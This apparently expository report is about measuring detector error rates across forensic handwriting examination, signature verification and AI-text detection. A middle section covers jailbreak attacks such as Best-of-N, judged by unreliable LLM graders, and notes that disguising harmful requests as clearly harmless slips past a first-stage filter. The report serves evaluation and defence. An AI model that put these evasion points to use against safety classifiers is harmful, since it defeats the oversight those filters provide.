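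Swofford and colleagues recommend measuring how well a method works by publishing how often it gives each possible answer, separately for same-source and different-source pairs. They imagine two methods that both make wrong identifications and wrong exclusions 1% of the time. One gives an inconclusive answer for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence of different sources if it comes from the first method, but of the same source if it comes from the second.

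Real abstentions carry information too. In the handwriting trial, examiners were 1.7 times as likely to abstain when the writers were different as when they were the same. *Firearm forensics black-box studies for examiners and algorithms using measured 3D surface topographies* (Chapnick and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider gap among 76 firearms examiners, who abstained on 254 of 693 different-source pairs (37%) but only 38 of 491 same-source pairs (8%). Deleting inconclusive answers before calculating a rate discards this information.

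Deleting abstentions can also produce absurd results. In Found and Rogers's trial, examiners abstained on authorship in all but two of their opinions on forgeries, and those two accepted the forgery as genuine. Without the abstentions, the miss rate would be two out of two, or 100%, instead of 0.06%.

### How abstaining lowers the error rate

Suppose an examiner judges 100 forged signatures, 60 crude and 40 skilful. If she has to answer every time, she accepts 1 crude forgery and 11 skilful ones. Now suppose she may abstain, and does so on 36 of the skilful forgeries, including 10 that she would otherwise have accepted.

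| | Answers every time | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries rejected | 88 | 62 |
| Forgeries accepted | 12 | 2 |
| No opinion | 0 | 36 |
| Misses as a share of all forgeries | 12% | 2% |
| Misses as a share of opinions given | 12% | 3% |
| Forgeries paid if the bank stops only rejected cheques | 12 | 38 |

Her miss rate has fallen from 12% to 2% or 3%, but she is no better at recognising forgeries. What happens to the 36 forged cheques on which she abstained depends on the bank. If it pays every cheque that she doesn't reject, 38 forgeries clear, far more than when she had to answer. If it pays only those she accepts, two clear, but it also stops every genuine cheque on which she abstains. A reader who sees only the 2% can't tell how many decisions she has left to the bank. Reports should therefore give the abstention rate beside the error rate, separately for forged and genuine signatures.

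Three participants in Hicklin and colleagues' trial never gave a firm conclusion, so they could not make what the researchers call an error. Two others abstained on 55% and 71% of their comparisons. Another examiner gave only firm conclusions and made just two errors, one on each kind of set, so examiners who readily give firm conclusions are not always careless.

Low error rates in firearms examination deserve the same scrutiny. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) estimates that when two items came from different guns, examiners wrongly matched them in 0.656% of bullet comparisons and 0.933% of cartridge case comparisons. According to *A call for open science in forensics* (2024), well over 40% of all comparisons in that study were inconclusive.

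Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, uses thresholds to explain how abstaining can lower the measured error rate. An examiner who may abstain has one threshold for identifying a source and another for excluding it, and gives no opinion on anything in between. Moving the thresholds apart leaves more hard cases out of the error rate. In his simulated example, the rate more than doubles when he includes the cases between the thresholds.

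Albright would have examiners choose between identification and exclusion every time and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Researchers could then calculate accuracy at each confidence level and draw a full ROC curve. The Merlino project came close to this design. Critics of such tests object that examiners can abstain in casework. Albright answers that a court could use an examiner's past accuracy at a given confidence level to judge how likely a new opinion at that level is to be right.

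This would work only if confidence means the same thing in the test and in the case. Albright shows that an examiner's confidence can mislead when marks are weathered, unless the examiner adjusts for the harder conditions. A skilled forgery could have the same effect, since examiners can find a comparison easy and still get it wrong.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second stage

A program can also abstain on a doubtful case and pass it on. Suppose an AI company runs a fast filter on every request. The filter blocks high-scoring requests, lets low-scoring ones through, and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate model. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it blocks 700, lets 20 through and passes on 280. The filter's own miss rate is 2%, and its abstention rate is 28%. If the second model misses a quarter of the 280, another 70 requests get through, and the whole system's miss rate is 9%.

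Testing the second model separately could make the system look much better than it is. If the model misses only 5% of ordinary harmful requests, a tester might expect it to miss 14 of the 280 and put the system's miss rate at 3.4%. But the second model gets mainly hard requests because the filter has already dealt with the easy ones, so the company has to measure the two stages together.

The filter's abstentions are less of a problem than an examiner's, because a second model handles them and the system reaches a decision on every request. But the 20 requests that the filter let through never reach the second model, so someone disguising a harmful request does best to make it look clearly harmless to the filter. By contrast, a colleague who checks every one of an examiner's conclusions also reviews the confident ones.

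### When a model keeps the score

In the trials with examiners, the researchers knew who had written each sample. Testers of safety classifiers have no such record, so someone has to decide whether the AI system's response to each attack is harmful. There are usually too many responses for people to read, so testers often use another language model, called a judge. The safeguard looks weaker than it is when the judge labels a harmless response harmful, because a failed attack then counts as a success, and stronger than it is when the judge misses a harmful one.

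*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human readers. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and tried them on four openly available language models using five attack methods. One method just repeats the request. Another, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times with random changes to the characters. A third uses a judge's verdicts to improve the attack as it runs.

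People labelled only the answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether an answer was harmful.

The human readers apparently found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. The paper gives the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the other way round, but it also reports that the number of answers falls from the least to the most harmful grade, which fits only with 22% being harmful. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about most of the answers it flagged.

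The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers. Humans had labeled half of these harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. For one judge, the AUC on one model's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

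These figures show that judges are right about only half of the answers that are hard to score, not half of all answers. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the comparison as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The hard answers still matter most for an attack's reported success rate, because testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one answer.

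That rule favours attacks with many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of recording a success. With 10,000 answers, it is almost certain to record one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example in which Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

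The researchers also offer a smaller test set of the 41 requests that judges score most reliably, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This set makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy, but it can't be used to measure how well a safeguard handles the requests that judges score least reliably, because it leaves them out.

### When an answer is partly harmful

Even a perfect reader can't always sort answers into harmful and harmless, since many give some of what the user asked for. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five grades:

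| Grade | What the model did | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused and explained why | Harmless |
| 2 | Seemed to engage but avoided the request | Harmless |
| 3 | Gave some relevant information, with large gaps or caveats | Harmful |
| 4 | Largely complied, with doubts or disclaimers | Harmful |
| 5 | Complied fully | Harmful |

Suppose that, of 100 answers, 40 receive grade 1, 20 grade 2, 18 grade 3, 12 grade 4 and 10 grade 5. If answers at or above the cut-off count as successes, the attack's success rate is 40% with a cut-off of 3, 22% with 4 and 10% with 5. Choosing a cut-off is much like deciding whether to count "probably written by" as an error. An average grade would avoid a cut-off, but it would treat two half-answers like one full answer and one refusal, even if one pair is much more dangerous than the other. Reporting how many answers received each grade lets readers apply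 their own cut-off.

The best cut-off depends on the attacker, since a grade 3 answer may be enough for an expert but not for a novice. Even a high grade doesn't guarantee that the instructions work, because the labellers assessed whether the model complied, and an answer could count as harmful even if its code wouldn't run. A success rate on this scale measures how often an attack gets a model to comply, which will be higher than the rate at which the attack produces something dangerous.

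### Correcting a success rate

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. Suppose an attack is tried on 200 requests and the judge flags one answer for each of 120 of them, a reported success rate of 60%. If people confirm that 40% of those answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 0.60 × 0.40 = 24%, or 48 requests.

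This correction removes false successes but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. If 10% of the 80 reported failures were in fact harmful, there were another 8 successes, and the true rate is 28%. In general,

true success rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of reported failures that were harmful.

The researchers can't estimate the last term because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed as safe. They explain that nearly all of these would have been harmless, so labelling them would have used up the budget and found few harmful ones. But even a small share of harmful answers can matter when there are many answers. If an attack produces 9,000 unflagged answers and one in 1,000 is harmful, it has succeeded nine times without anyone noticing.

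Each attack's success rate must also be corrected using the precision measured for that attack. Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 80% and a precision of 30%, and another has 40% and 90%. The corrected rates are 24% and 36%, so the second attack is more effective even though its reported rate was half as high. Correcting both rates with the same average precision would still have ranked the first attack higher.

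Multiplying by precision is also too harsh when the judge flags several answers to the same request. If each flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The true figure is probably below 71%, since a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones.

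## How much does the error rate rise with the forger's skill?

Trials with document examiners usually pool the work of all the forgers, although some people forge much better than others. Dewhurst, Found and Rogers (2008) compared forgeries by calligraphers and laypeople in *Are expert penmen better than lay people at producing simulations*. Forty-two examiners judged 100 genuine, disguised and simulated signatures. Of their 3,100 opinions, 1,254 were correct, 224 misleading and 1,622 inconclusive. The calligraphers' forgeries misled examiners about four times as often as the laypeople's did.

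Misleading opinions made up 7.2% of the total, but this isn't a miss rate, because it includes opinions on genuine and disguised signatures. The fourfold difference is more useful, because a miss rate depends on the mix of forgeries tested. Suppose examiners accept 2% of lay forgeries and 8% of calligraphers' forgeries. The same examiners would have a miss rate of 5% in a trial with equal numbers of each, and 2.6% in a trial where one forgery in ten was a calligrapher's.

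Hammond (2009), in *Forensic Document Examiners' Expertise in the Examination of Text-Based Signatures*, found an even more uneven pattern. Eleven examiners, five working alone and six in pairs, compared 60 questioned signatures with 18 exemplars. Eight lay forgers had produced 45 of the 60, so the eight sets of answers contained 360 opinions on forgeries. Seven of these opinions (1.9%) were misleading. All seven were hedged, came from one examiner, and concerned signatures by the same forger.

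Hammond's summary omits the number of signatures each forger made, so the successful forger's miss rate can only be given as a range. That forger made at least seven of the 45 signatures and at most 38, since each of the other seven forgers made at least one. With eight opinions on every signature, the miss rate for this forger's work was between 2.3% and 12.5% overall, and between 18% and 100% for the examiner who made the mistakes. The miss rate for the other seven forgers was zero.

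No other examiner accepted the seven signatures, and this examiner accepted none of the other forgers' signatures. A bank that employed this examiner would have had good reason to worry about this forger, but would not have learned this from the 1.9% average.

### Six kinds of forgery against one machine

Varying the forger is easier when the detector is a machine, because a machine doesn't tire and applies the same threshold every time. Ballard and colleagues collected 11,038 handwriting samples from 50 people on tablet computers that recorded the pen's movements. The participants wrote two-word phrases instead of signatures, partly for privacy.

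The detector measured 36 features of the writing, 15 of shape and 21 of timing. For each feature, it stored the range covered by the real writer's samples, plus some tolerance. It then counted how many features of a new sample fell outside their ranges, and accepted the sample if that count was no higher than the threshold.

| Kind of forgery | How it came about | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
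| Naive | Someone else wrote the same phrase naturally | 5.5% |
| Naive, similar style | The same, but only from people with a similar style of writing | No single figure |
| Static | The forger saw an image of the target's writing | 6.0% |
| Dynamic | The forger saw a replay of the pen's movements | 7.9% |
| Trained | A talented forger had instruction and time to practise | 20.6% |
| Generated | A program joined fragments of the target's other writing | 27.4% |

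Deliberate forgeries were barely more successful than writing that made no attempt to imitate the victim. At some thresholds, the natural writing of people with a similar style did better than static or dynamic forgeries. The researchers attribute this to people writing unnaturally when they concentrate on forging. An attacker can therefore do better by choosing someone who already writes like the victim than by showing an ordinary person what to copy.

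Nine people who had done well in the earlier rounds raised the error rate to 20.6%. The researchers explained what handwriting systems measure and assigned each forger the writing style (cursive, block or mixed) they imitated best. The forgers could replay the target's writing, compare their attempts with it and submit the attempt they liked most. The session took about two hours.

The equal error rate understates the effect of training the forgers, because the threshold at which it is measured also changes. With dynamic forgeries, the two error rates were equal when the detector allowed seven errors. With trained forgeries, they were equal at four, and at that setting the detector rejected about a fifth of genuine samples. An operator who had tested only with dynamic forgeries would have left the threshold at seven. At that setting, training raised the acceptance rate by 47 percentage points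 for forgers who imitated mixed writing, 34 for block writing and 18 for cursive. The system would therefore have accepted at least 47% of the trained forgeries of mixed writing, despite a measured equal error rate of 7.9%.

Training may not explain the whole increase, because the forgers were also talented and 60% of their targets were the ten people whose writing was easiest to forge. The easy targets seem to explain little of it, though. When the researchers gave both rounds the same mixture of easy and hard targets, the rate fell only from 20.6% to 20.0%.

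Talent can't explain the improvement either, since the researchers compared the same nine people before and after training. If anything, people picked for a good result should do slightly worse the next time, because good results are partly luck. But only talented people received the training, so the experiment can't show what two hours of it would do for an average forger. It also can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effects of practice and of being able to discard bad attempts.

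The detector's design may have exaggerated the difference between the two error rates. The researchers chose its 36 features partly by how often the dynamic forgers had failed to reproduce them, and then tested it on dynamic forgeries. That probably made the 7.9% too low. The trained forgeries were new to the detector, so their error rate is probably more realistic.

The generated forgeries needed no human skill. For each target, the program had 15 samples of the person's other writing and used about seven of them in a typical forgery. It joined fragments averaging fewer than two letters, and estimated the gaps, timing and connecting strokes from the writing of people with a similar style. Its forgeries did better than those of the trained humans, even though the researchers didn't select the best ones for testing. However, the attacker needs recordings of the victim's pen movements, which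 are harder to get than handwriting on paper. The researchers left open whether trained forgers could fool a document examiner.

Later generators work on images too. In *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (2024), several verification systems accepted as genuine between 17.5% and 28.75% of the signatures made by a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. These are miss rates, so they are not comparable with the equal error rates in the table.

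### What the forger gets to see

Sanchez-Reillo, Amores-Duran and colleagues, at Carlos III University of Madrid, increased the forger's knowledge in seven steps. In an ordinary test on one signature tablet, the algorithm had an equal error rate of 1.4%. They kept the threshold from that test and asked people to forge the signatures of at least ten strangers. At each step, the forgers could try as often as they liked before submitting five forgeries, but they never learned how well an attempt had scored.

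| What the forger had | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the signature | 0.4% |
| Its image for five seconds | 20.6% |
| Its image throughout | 40.8% |
| Its image to trace | 60.9% |
| One replay of the pen's movements | 55.1% |
| Controlled replays | 61.3% |
| Controlled replays and the image to trace | 81.3% |

The pattern was similar on the four other devices, which included a phone and an iPad. The last step, tracing, matters less than it seems to, because a customer at a counter can't easily trace a signature, and the researchers question whether tracing is a real threat. But five seconds with an image of the signature raised the miss rate about fiftyfold, and it is hard to hide a signature from anyone who handles a cheque.

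Seeing an image of the target's handwriting barely helped Ballard and colleagues' forgers, who raised the equal error rate only from 5.5% to 6.0%. One reason is that the naive forgeries in that study already had the right words, in someone else's handwriting, whereas the Madrid forgers began with no knowledge of the signature. Another is that Ballard and colleagues calculated the 6.0% after readjusting the threshold, while Sanchez-Reillo and colleagues left theirs unchanged, as would an operator who didn't know about the forgers.

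Seeing the pen's movements helped the Madrid forgers less than the researchers had expected, and the researchers wondered whether the algorithm was really analysing movement. Detectors that do analyse it can get worse with each increase in the forger's skill. The collection described in *BiosecurID* (2021) contains forgeries at four levels. At the first, the forger sees the signature once and copies it immediately. At the second, he practises for a minute first. At the third, he sees three replays and practises, and at the fourth, he sees as many replays as he wants and practises. *Robustness of Signature Verification Systems to Imitators with Increasing Skills* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues, 2009) tested three detectors on signatures of 133 people from this collection. Two that looked only at the image got clearly worse only at the highest level. The third, which used the pen's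 movements, got worse with every level, though it remained the most accurate of the three.

The same forgers took part in all four sessions, so by the last one they had both more information and more experience. Whichever of these matters more, the bank has some control over the effect. When the researchers gave the movement-based detector 12 genuine signatures from three sessions instead of four from one session, its equal error rate fell by 59% to 69%, and the forger's level hardly mattered. Most of the improvement came from spreading the samples over several sessions, because four signatures from one sitting show too little of how a person's writing varies.

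Adding a forgery detector was less successful in the Madrid test. The manufacturer saw the results, but not the forgeries, and produced a new version designed to detect imitations. It flagged only 15.7% of forgeries, as well as 7.1% of genuine signatures. It flagged far more (48.8%) of the signatures from people who had not tried to imitate anyone, but the algorithm already kept those impostors out.

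### Random and skilled forgeries in recent systems

Researchers now test signature programs on much larger collections and often give separate rates for random and skilled forgeries. *SVC-onGoing* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes an open competition for programs that use pen movements. The final test has signatures from 194 people, 75 of whom signed with a stylus in an office and 119 with a finger on their own phones. Four people forged each signature, first from an image and then with knowledge of the movements.

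The winning program's equal error rate in the office task was 3.33% overall, with 1.75% on random forgeries and 4.66% on skilled ones. The competition also included a simple baseline that uses dynamic time warping, a method that stretches one signature in time to line it up with another and then measures the remaining difference. In the same task, the baseline had the lowest error rate on random forgeries, 1.00%, but one of the highest on skilled forgeries, 16.83%. A bank that tested software only on random forgeries would therefore have ranked the baseline first.

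Later systems show a similar gap. *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* (2025) and *GAFSV-Net* (Singhal and Sundaram, 2026) both report separate error rates by forger skill, and compare results using one exemplar with results using four.

| System | Conditions | Random forgeries | Skilled forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner (Tolosana and colleagues) | Stylus, office | 1.75% | 4.66% |
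| Competition winner (Tolosana and colleagues) | Finger, phone | 4.25% | 9.03% |
| Baseline (Tolosana and colleagues) | Stylus, office | 1.00% | 16.83% |
| *Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* | One exemplar | 2.28% | 8.16% |
| *Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* | Four exemplars | 1.26% | 6.22% |
| *GAFSV-Net* | One exemplar | 2.35% | 9.41% |
| *GAFSV-Net* | Four exemplars | 1.25% | 6.01% |

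Excluding the baseline, skilled forgers raise the equal error rate by a factor of two to five. The rows come from different collections, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Even within their own data, Singhal and Sundaram found that the rate for skilled forgeries ranged from 2.97% to 11.55% across collections, while the rate for random forgeries never exceeded 1.87% with four exemplars. They attribute the highest rate to greater variation among the genuine signatures, which were written in five different postures and settings.

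They also show that a test with random forgeries can hide a weakness. One version of their program used only the shape of the signature, and another used how speed, pressure and direction changed over time. On random forgeries, the two had almost the same equal error rate, 2.01% and 1.98%. On skilled forgeries, the rate was 15.68% for the shape-only version and 8.42% for the other. Shape is enough to tell two strangers' signatures apart, but it is also the easiest feature for a forger to copy.

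Random forgeries have the same drawback when used for training. According to *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2026), they are too widely scattered to teach a program much about skilled forgeries. Its remedy is to train on the examples closest to genuine signatures. Similarity also mattered in Ballard and colleagues' experiment, where people with similar handwriting made better accidental forgers.

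Some recent figures look far better. Li and Yang (2026), in *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba*, report an equal error rate of about 0.6% on skilled forgeries from MCYT, a well-known collection. *GAFSV-Net*, by Singhal and Sundaram, reports 5.57% on the same collection. The two papers differ in their test rules as well as their methods. Singhal and Sundaram use one threshold for everybody, whereas Li and Yang find the threshold for each writer at which that writer's two error rates are equal. Finding that threshold requires forgeries of each person's signature, which a bank opening a new account doesn't have. Li and Yang also use five exemplars instead of four. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show that one program is nine times as good as the other.

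"Skilled" also means different things in these tests. For the competition's final test, the organisers used machine learning to select only the best forgeries. This makes the test harder than one with every forgery the volunteers produced, and resembles a forger who makes many copies and submits only the best. The winner's combined rate in the office task hardly changed between the development data (3.32%) and the final test (3.33%), while the baseline's rose from 7.71% to 13.08%. The final test also used different people, so selection may not be the only cause of the baseline's increase.

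If researchers could measure the quality of a forgery directly, they could say whether two tests were equally hard. *On measuring forgery quality in online signatures* (2012) proposes such a measure, adapted from one its researchers had used to describe a person's own signature. They checked it against the results of three types of detector on static, dynamic and professional forgeries from four collections. The measure is useful for comparing tests of machines, but it may rank forgeries differently from an examiner with a microscope, and it can only grade forgeries that someone has already made. More basically, Ballard and colleagues point out that nobody has a firm definition of a good forger, or a way to prove that a better one doesn't exist.

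### Does practice help?

Learning to forge may be harder than the two hours of training in Ballard and colleagues' experiment might suggest. *Forgers Born Not Made*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes an experiment by the British document examiner Robert Radley. He asked 25 people with no experience to practise three signatures on five occasions and offered a small cash prize for the best results. Of the 75 final forgeries, he judged 34 to be equal to or worse than the person's earlier attempts, 38 slightly better and three much better. Only five of the 25 people could produce a reasonable likeness.

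Practice sometimes did harm, because many participants repeated the same mistake in forming a letter until it became a habit. Radley concludes that people can't exceed their own best handwriting, and that someone with poor handwriting therefore can't imitate a fluent and complex signature. However, his results are one examiner's assessment of quality, and a clumsy forgery may still get past a busy cashier or a simple program.

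Instruction did little to improve forgeries in a study by Hayes (2009). Students copied signatures once without guidance and again a week later with some advice, and could earn extra marks for a good effort. A document examiner graded the results and found them very poor in general. The women did slightly better than the men, especially after the advice, but still not well. The task may have been unusually hard, because most of the students had learned to write in the 1980s and the signatures came from older people taught the Palmer System, an earlier style of American handwriting. Ballard and colleagues instead gave each forger a familiar style to copy.

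Unlike Radley or Hayes, Belem de Oliveira and Guest (2015), in *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy*, gave forgers a score after every attempt. Fifteen people copied signatures from an image, and a commercial program rated each copy from 0 to 100. On simple signatures, most forgers improved over five attempts. Their average score stayed roughly flat on signatures of medium complexity, and it went up and down on complex ones as they experimented.

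From a score, a forger can tell whether an attempt was better than the last one but not which stroke to change. That may be why scores helped only with simple signatures, where there was little to get wrong. Everyone also started with the simple signatures, so some of the early improvement may have come from getting used to the tablet. The researchers point out that most forgeries scored below 80 and suggest that a threshold of 80 would keep those out. They give no scores for genuine signatures written later, so it isn't clear how many honest customers that threshold would reject.

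Differences in forgers' talent may explain why these studies' results differ. Practice, advice and feedback seem to help untalented forgers little, but they may help talented ones a great deal, particularly if those forgers know what the detector measures and can pick their best attempt. This is still a guess, because no study here gave the same training to both groups. Even experienced forgers can fail against good examiners after a week's practice, as they almost completely did in Found and Rogers's trial.

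### Easy targets

Forgers can also improve their chances by choosing whose signature to forge. *Distinctiveness, complexity, and repeatability of online signature templates* (2018) compares signatures of different complexity at the same threshold. Programs accepted fewer skilled forgeries of the more complex signatures in two collections and with all three verification methods tested. Scurich and colleagues found the same general pattern with examiners.

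Legibility seems to matter as well. Belem de Oliveira and Guest asked ten people how hard nine signatures would be to forge, and the signatures these people called simple were mostly ones they could read. Signatures that used less ink were also easier to forge in practice. The least resistant signatures in the Madrid test were clearly written names in a conventional style, while the most resistant had overlapping strokes and no recognisable letters. Some of the resistant ones looked very simple, though, and Sanchez-Reillo and colleagues reached no firm conclusion when they tried to predict resistance from length, speed and acceleration.

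A bank has little control over how its customers sign, but it can check signatures that are easy to forge more carefully or require a second form of identification. It needs separate miss rates for easy and hard signatures to decide where to take these measures.

### The average forger and the best one

The earlier formula for manipulated and unmanipulated inputs extends to several types of adversary:

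overall miss rate = sum over adversary types of (share of attempts × miss rate for that type).

Suppose eight forgers each make the same number of attempts in a trial. One succeeds 20% of the time and the other seven never do, so the overall miss rate is ⅛ × 20% + ⅞ × 0% = 2.5%. That figure is right for a bank whose forgers have the same mix of skill and are equally active. But an adversary who can hire the best forger has a 20% chance with each forgery, and a better chance of succeeding at least once if the bank allows repeated attempts.

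The trial's organisers determine each forger's share of the attempts when they recruit. Outside the trial, the shares depend on who makes money from forging, because people who forge badly are likely to give up or get caught, while those who succeed have good reason to continue. If the best forger comes to make half of all attempts, the overall miss rate rises from 2.5% to 10%, even though no forger has become more skilful and the detector is the same.

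A small trial may not include a good forger. If one person in eight has the talent, a trial with two randomly chosen forgers has a 77% chance of including no talented ones (⅞ × ⅞). The chance is still 34% with eight forgers, and 7% with 20. The near-perfect result against Found and Rogers's two experienced forgers is therefore weak evidence about the best forger a criminal could find.

Reporting the rate for the most successful forger in a trial is sensible, but that rate can be too high because someone will come first by luck even if all the forgers are equally good. Suppose eight forgers each make 40 attempts and each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success. There is a 48% chance that at least one forger will succeed three times or more, giving an observed rate of at least 7.5%. The organisers can check whether the winner was skilled or lucky by giving that person a fresh set of signatures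 and counting only the new results. One forger in the Madrid test came first in every ranking the researchers published, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

The best forger's 20% is also an average over the signatures in the trial. If a third of the signatures were simple, and the forger succeeded with 40% of those and 10% of the rest, the average would still be 20%. An adversary who could choose both the best forger and an account with a simple signature would then have a 40% chance of success, 16 times the trial's overall average.

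## Can a good enough imitation defeat any detector?

If a forger's signatures varied in exactly the same way as the account holder's, no examiner or program could do better than guess. Real forgeries fall short of that, and the total variation distance (TV) measures by how much. TV is 0 when genuine and forged inputs have the same distribution, and 1 when no input could belong to both groups. TV limits how well any detector can do using only those inputs.

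### From overlap to a limit

Suppose a bank's scanner records only how hesitant the strokes of a signature look, with these invented results:

| Hesitation | Genuine signatures | Forged signatures | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Slight | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Marked | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The last column adds up to 60%, which is the overlap between the two groups. TV is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.4. It is also the largest gap between the shares of forgeries and genuine signatures that fall into any one set of categories. Here the gap is largest for "slight or marked", which contains 70% of the forgeries and 30% of the genuine signatures.

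At any threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs, and the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is the gap for that set. It follows that

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV.

If the bank flags only marked hesitation, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points. If it also flags slight hesitation, the difference is 40 points, the largest any rule can achieve. This maximum is the total variation distance (TV), so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, or 60% here.

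Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to limit the AUC. They were interested in telling AI-written text from human writing, but the result holds for any two distributions. At a false-alarm rate of *x*, the detection rate can't exceed *x* + TV, and it can't exceed 1. The highest possible ROC curve therefore starts at a detection rate of TV, rises at 45 degrees and runs flat once it reaches 1. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

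AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.1, the AUC is at most 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 of guessing.

Even the best detector may not reach this cap. In the hesitation example, the cap is 0.82 but the best AUC is only 0.725. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a special case in which a detector does reach it. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, claim that the best detector always does. This claim is too strong because the best detector can always achieve a difference between true and false positive rates equal to TV at one threshold, but the AUC depends on all thresholds.

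The limit also depends on what the detector observes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a better classifier can't recover information that the observation doesn't contain. If a scan hides pen pressure, for example, the total variation distance between genuine and forged writing is larger for an examiner who has the original document than for one who has only the scan.

### Losing a usable threshold

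Low false-alarm rates are demanding. In an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, a detector can catch more than 90% of AI-written texts with a false-alarm rate below 1% only if the TV is above 0.89. At that distance, the cap on the AUC is already 0.994.

Suppose the suspicion scores of genuine and forged signatures follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for forgeries. Better imitation brings the two averages closer together. Forgeries are rare, so the bank accepts false alarms on only 1% of genuine signatures to avoid flagging mostly honest customers. This puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the genuine average.

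| Distance between averages | TV | AUC | Forgeries detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9% |

When forgers improve and the distance falls from 3 to 2, the AUC drops only from 0.98 to 0.92, but the bank loses half of its detections. At a distance of 1, the AUC is still well above 0.5, but the bank misses 91% of forgeries. The bank could raise the difference between its detection and false-alarm rates to 38 percentage points, the maximum set by the TV, but only by flagging 31% of genuine signatures.

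Forged scores may be more spread out than genuine ones, for example because some forgers are clumsy and others are skilled. If the averages are 1 standard deviation apart but the forged scores vary twice as much as the genuine ones, the bank detects 25% of forgeries, compared with 9% when the two spreads are equal. Yet the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.67, so a bank that compared the two situations by AUC would wrongly conclude that it catches more forgeries when the spreads are equal.

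### Several samples from one source

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues from the bound that detecting AI-written text will work only until language models imitate human writing closely enough. Chakraborty and colleagues argue, however, that a detector often has more than one sample. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, small differences accumulate. As the number of posts grows, the TV between a collection of human posts and a collection of bot posts approaches 1, however small the TV is for a single post, as long as it isn't zero.

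In the bell-curve example, adding the scores of *n* independent signatures multiplies the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, by √*n*. If one signature gives a distance of 1, four give 2, nine give 3 and 16 give 4. If the bank holds false alarms at 1%, its detection rate rises from 9% for a single signature to 95% for a batch of 16 by the same forger.

Chakraborty and colleagues say that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a forger who halves the TV makes the detector collect four times as many. That is right when every forgery is slightly off. In the bell-curve model, for example, if the TV for one signature is 0.1, it takes about 250 signatures to raise the TV to 0.95. But if one forged signature in ten has a flaw that genuine signatures never have, the TV for one signature is also 0.1, and 30 signatures are enough for a 96% chance of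 finding the flaw at least once.

The researchers also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.73 when it saw one text and 0.97 when it saw two from the same source. This improvement is surprisingly large, because in the bell-curve model a second sample would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81. The training data was also rearranged into pairs, which may have helped the classifier in other ways. In other tests, the AUC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as they received more text. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

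Half a page of forged handwriting should usually be easier to recognise as fake than a forged signature. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, because the detector can ignore it, but the error rate may not fall to zero. For example, if the forger can imitate everything perfectly except the opening line, further pages add no evidence.

The lines of a letter are also not independent samples. The writer produced them with the same pen, in the same posture and perhaps in the same hurry, so the second line partly repeats the evidence in the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that a detector needs more of them than it would if they were independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that many users can't get more samples. For example, a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

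An adversary can also mix genuine material with the imitation. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives bounds in which a human-like share *α* of the text multiplies the useful distance by 1 − *α*. If half the text is human-like, the detector needs four times as much text for the same guarantee.

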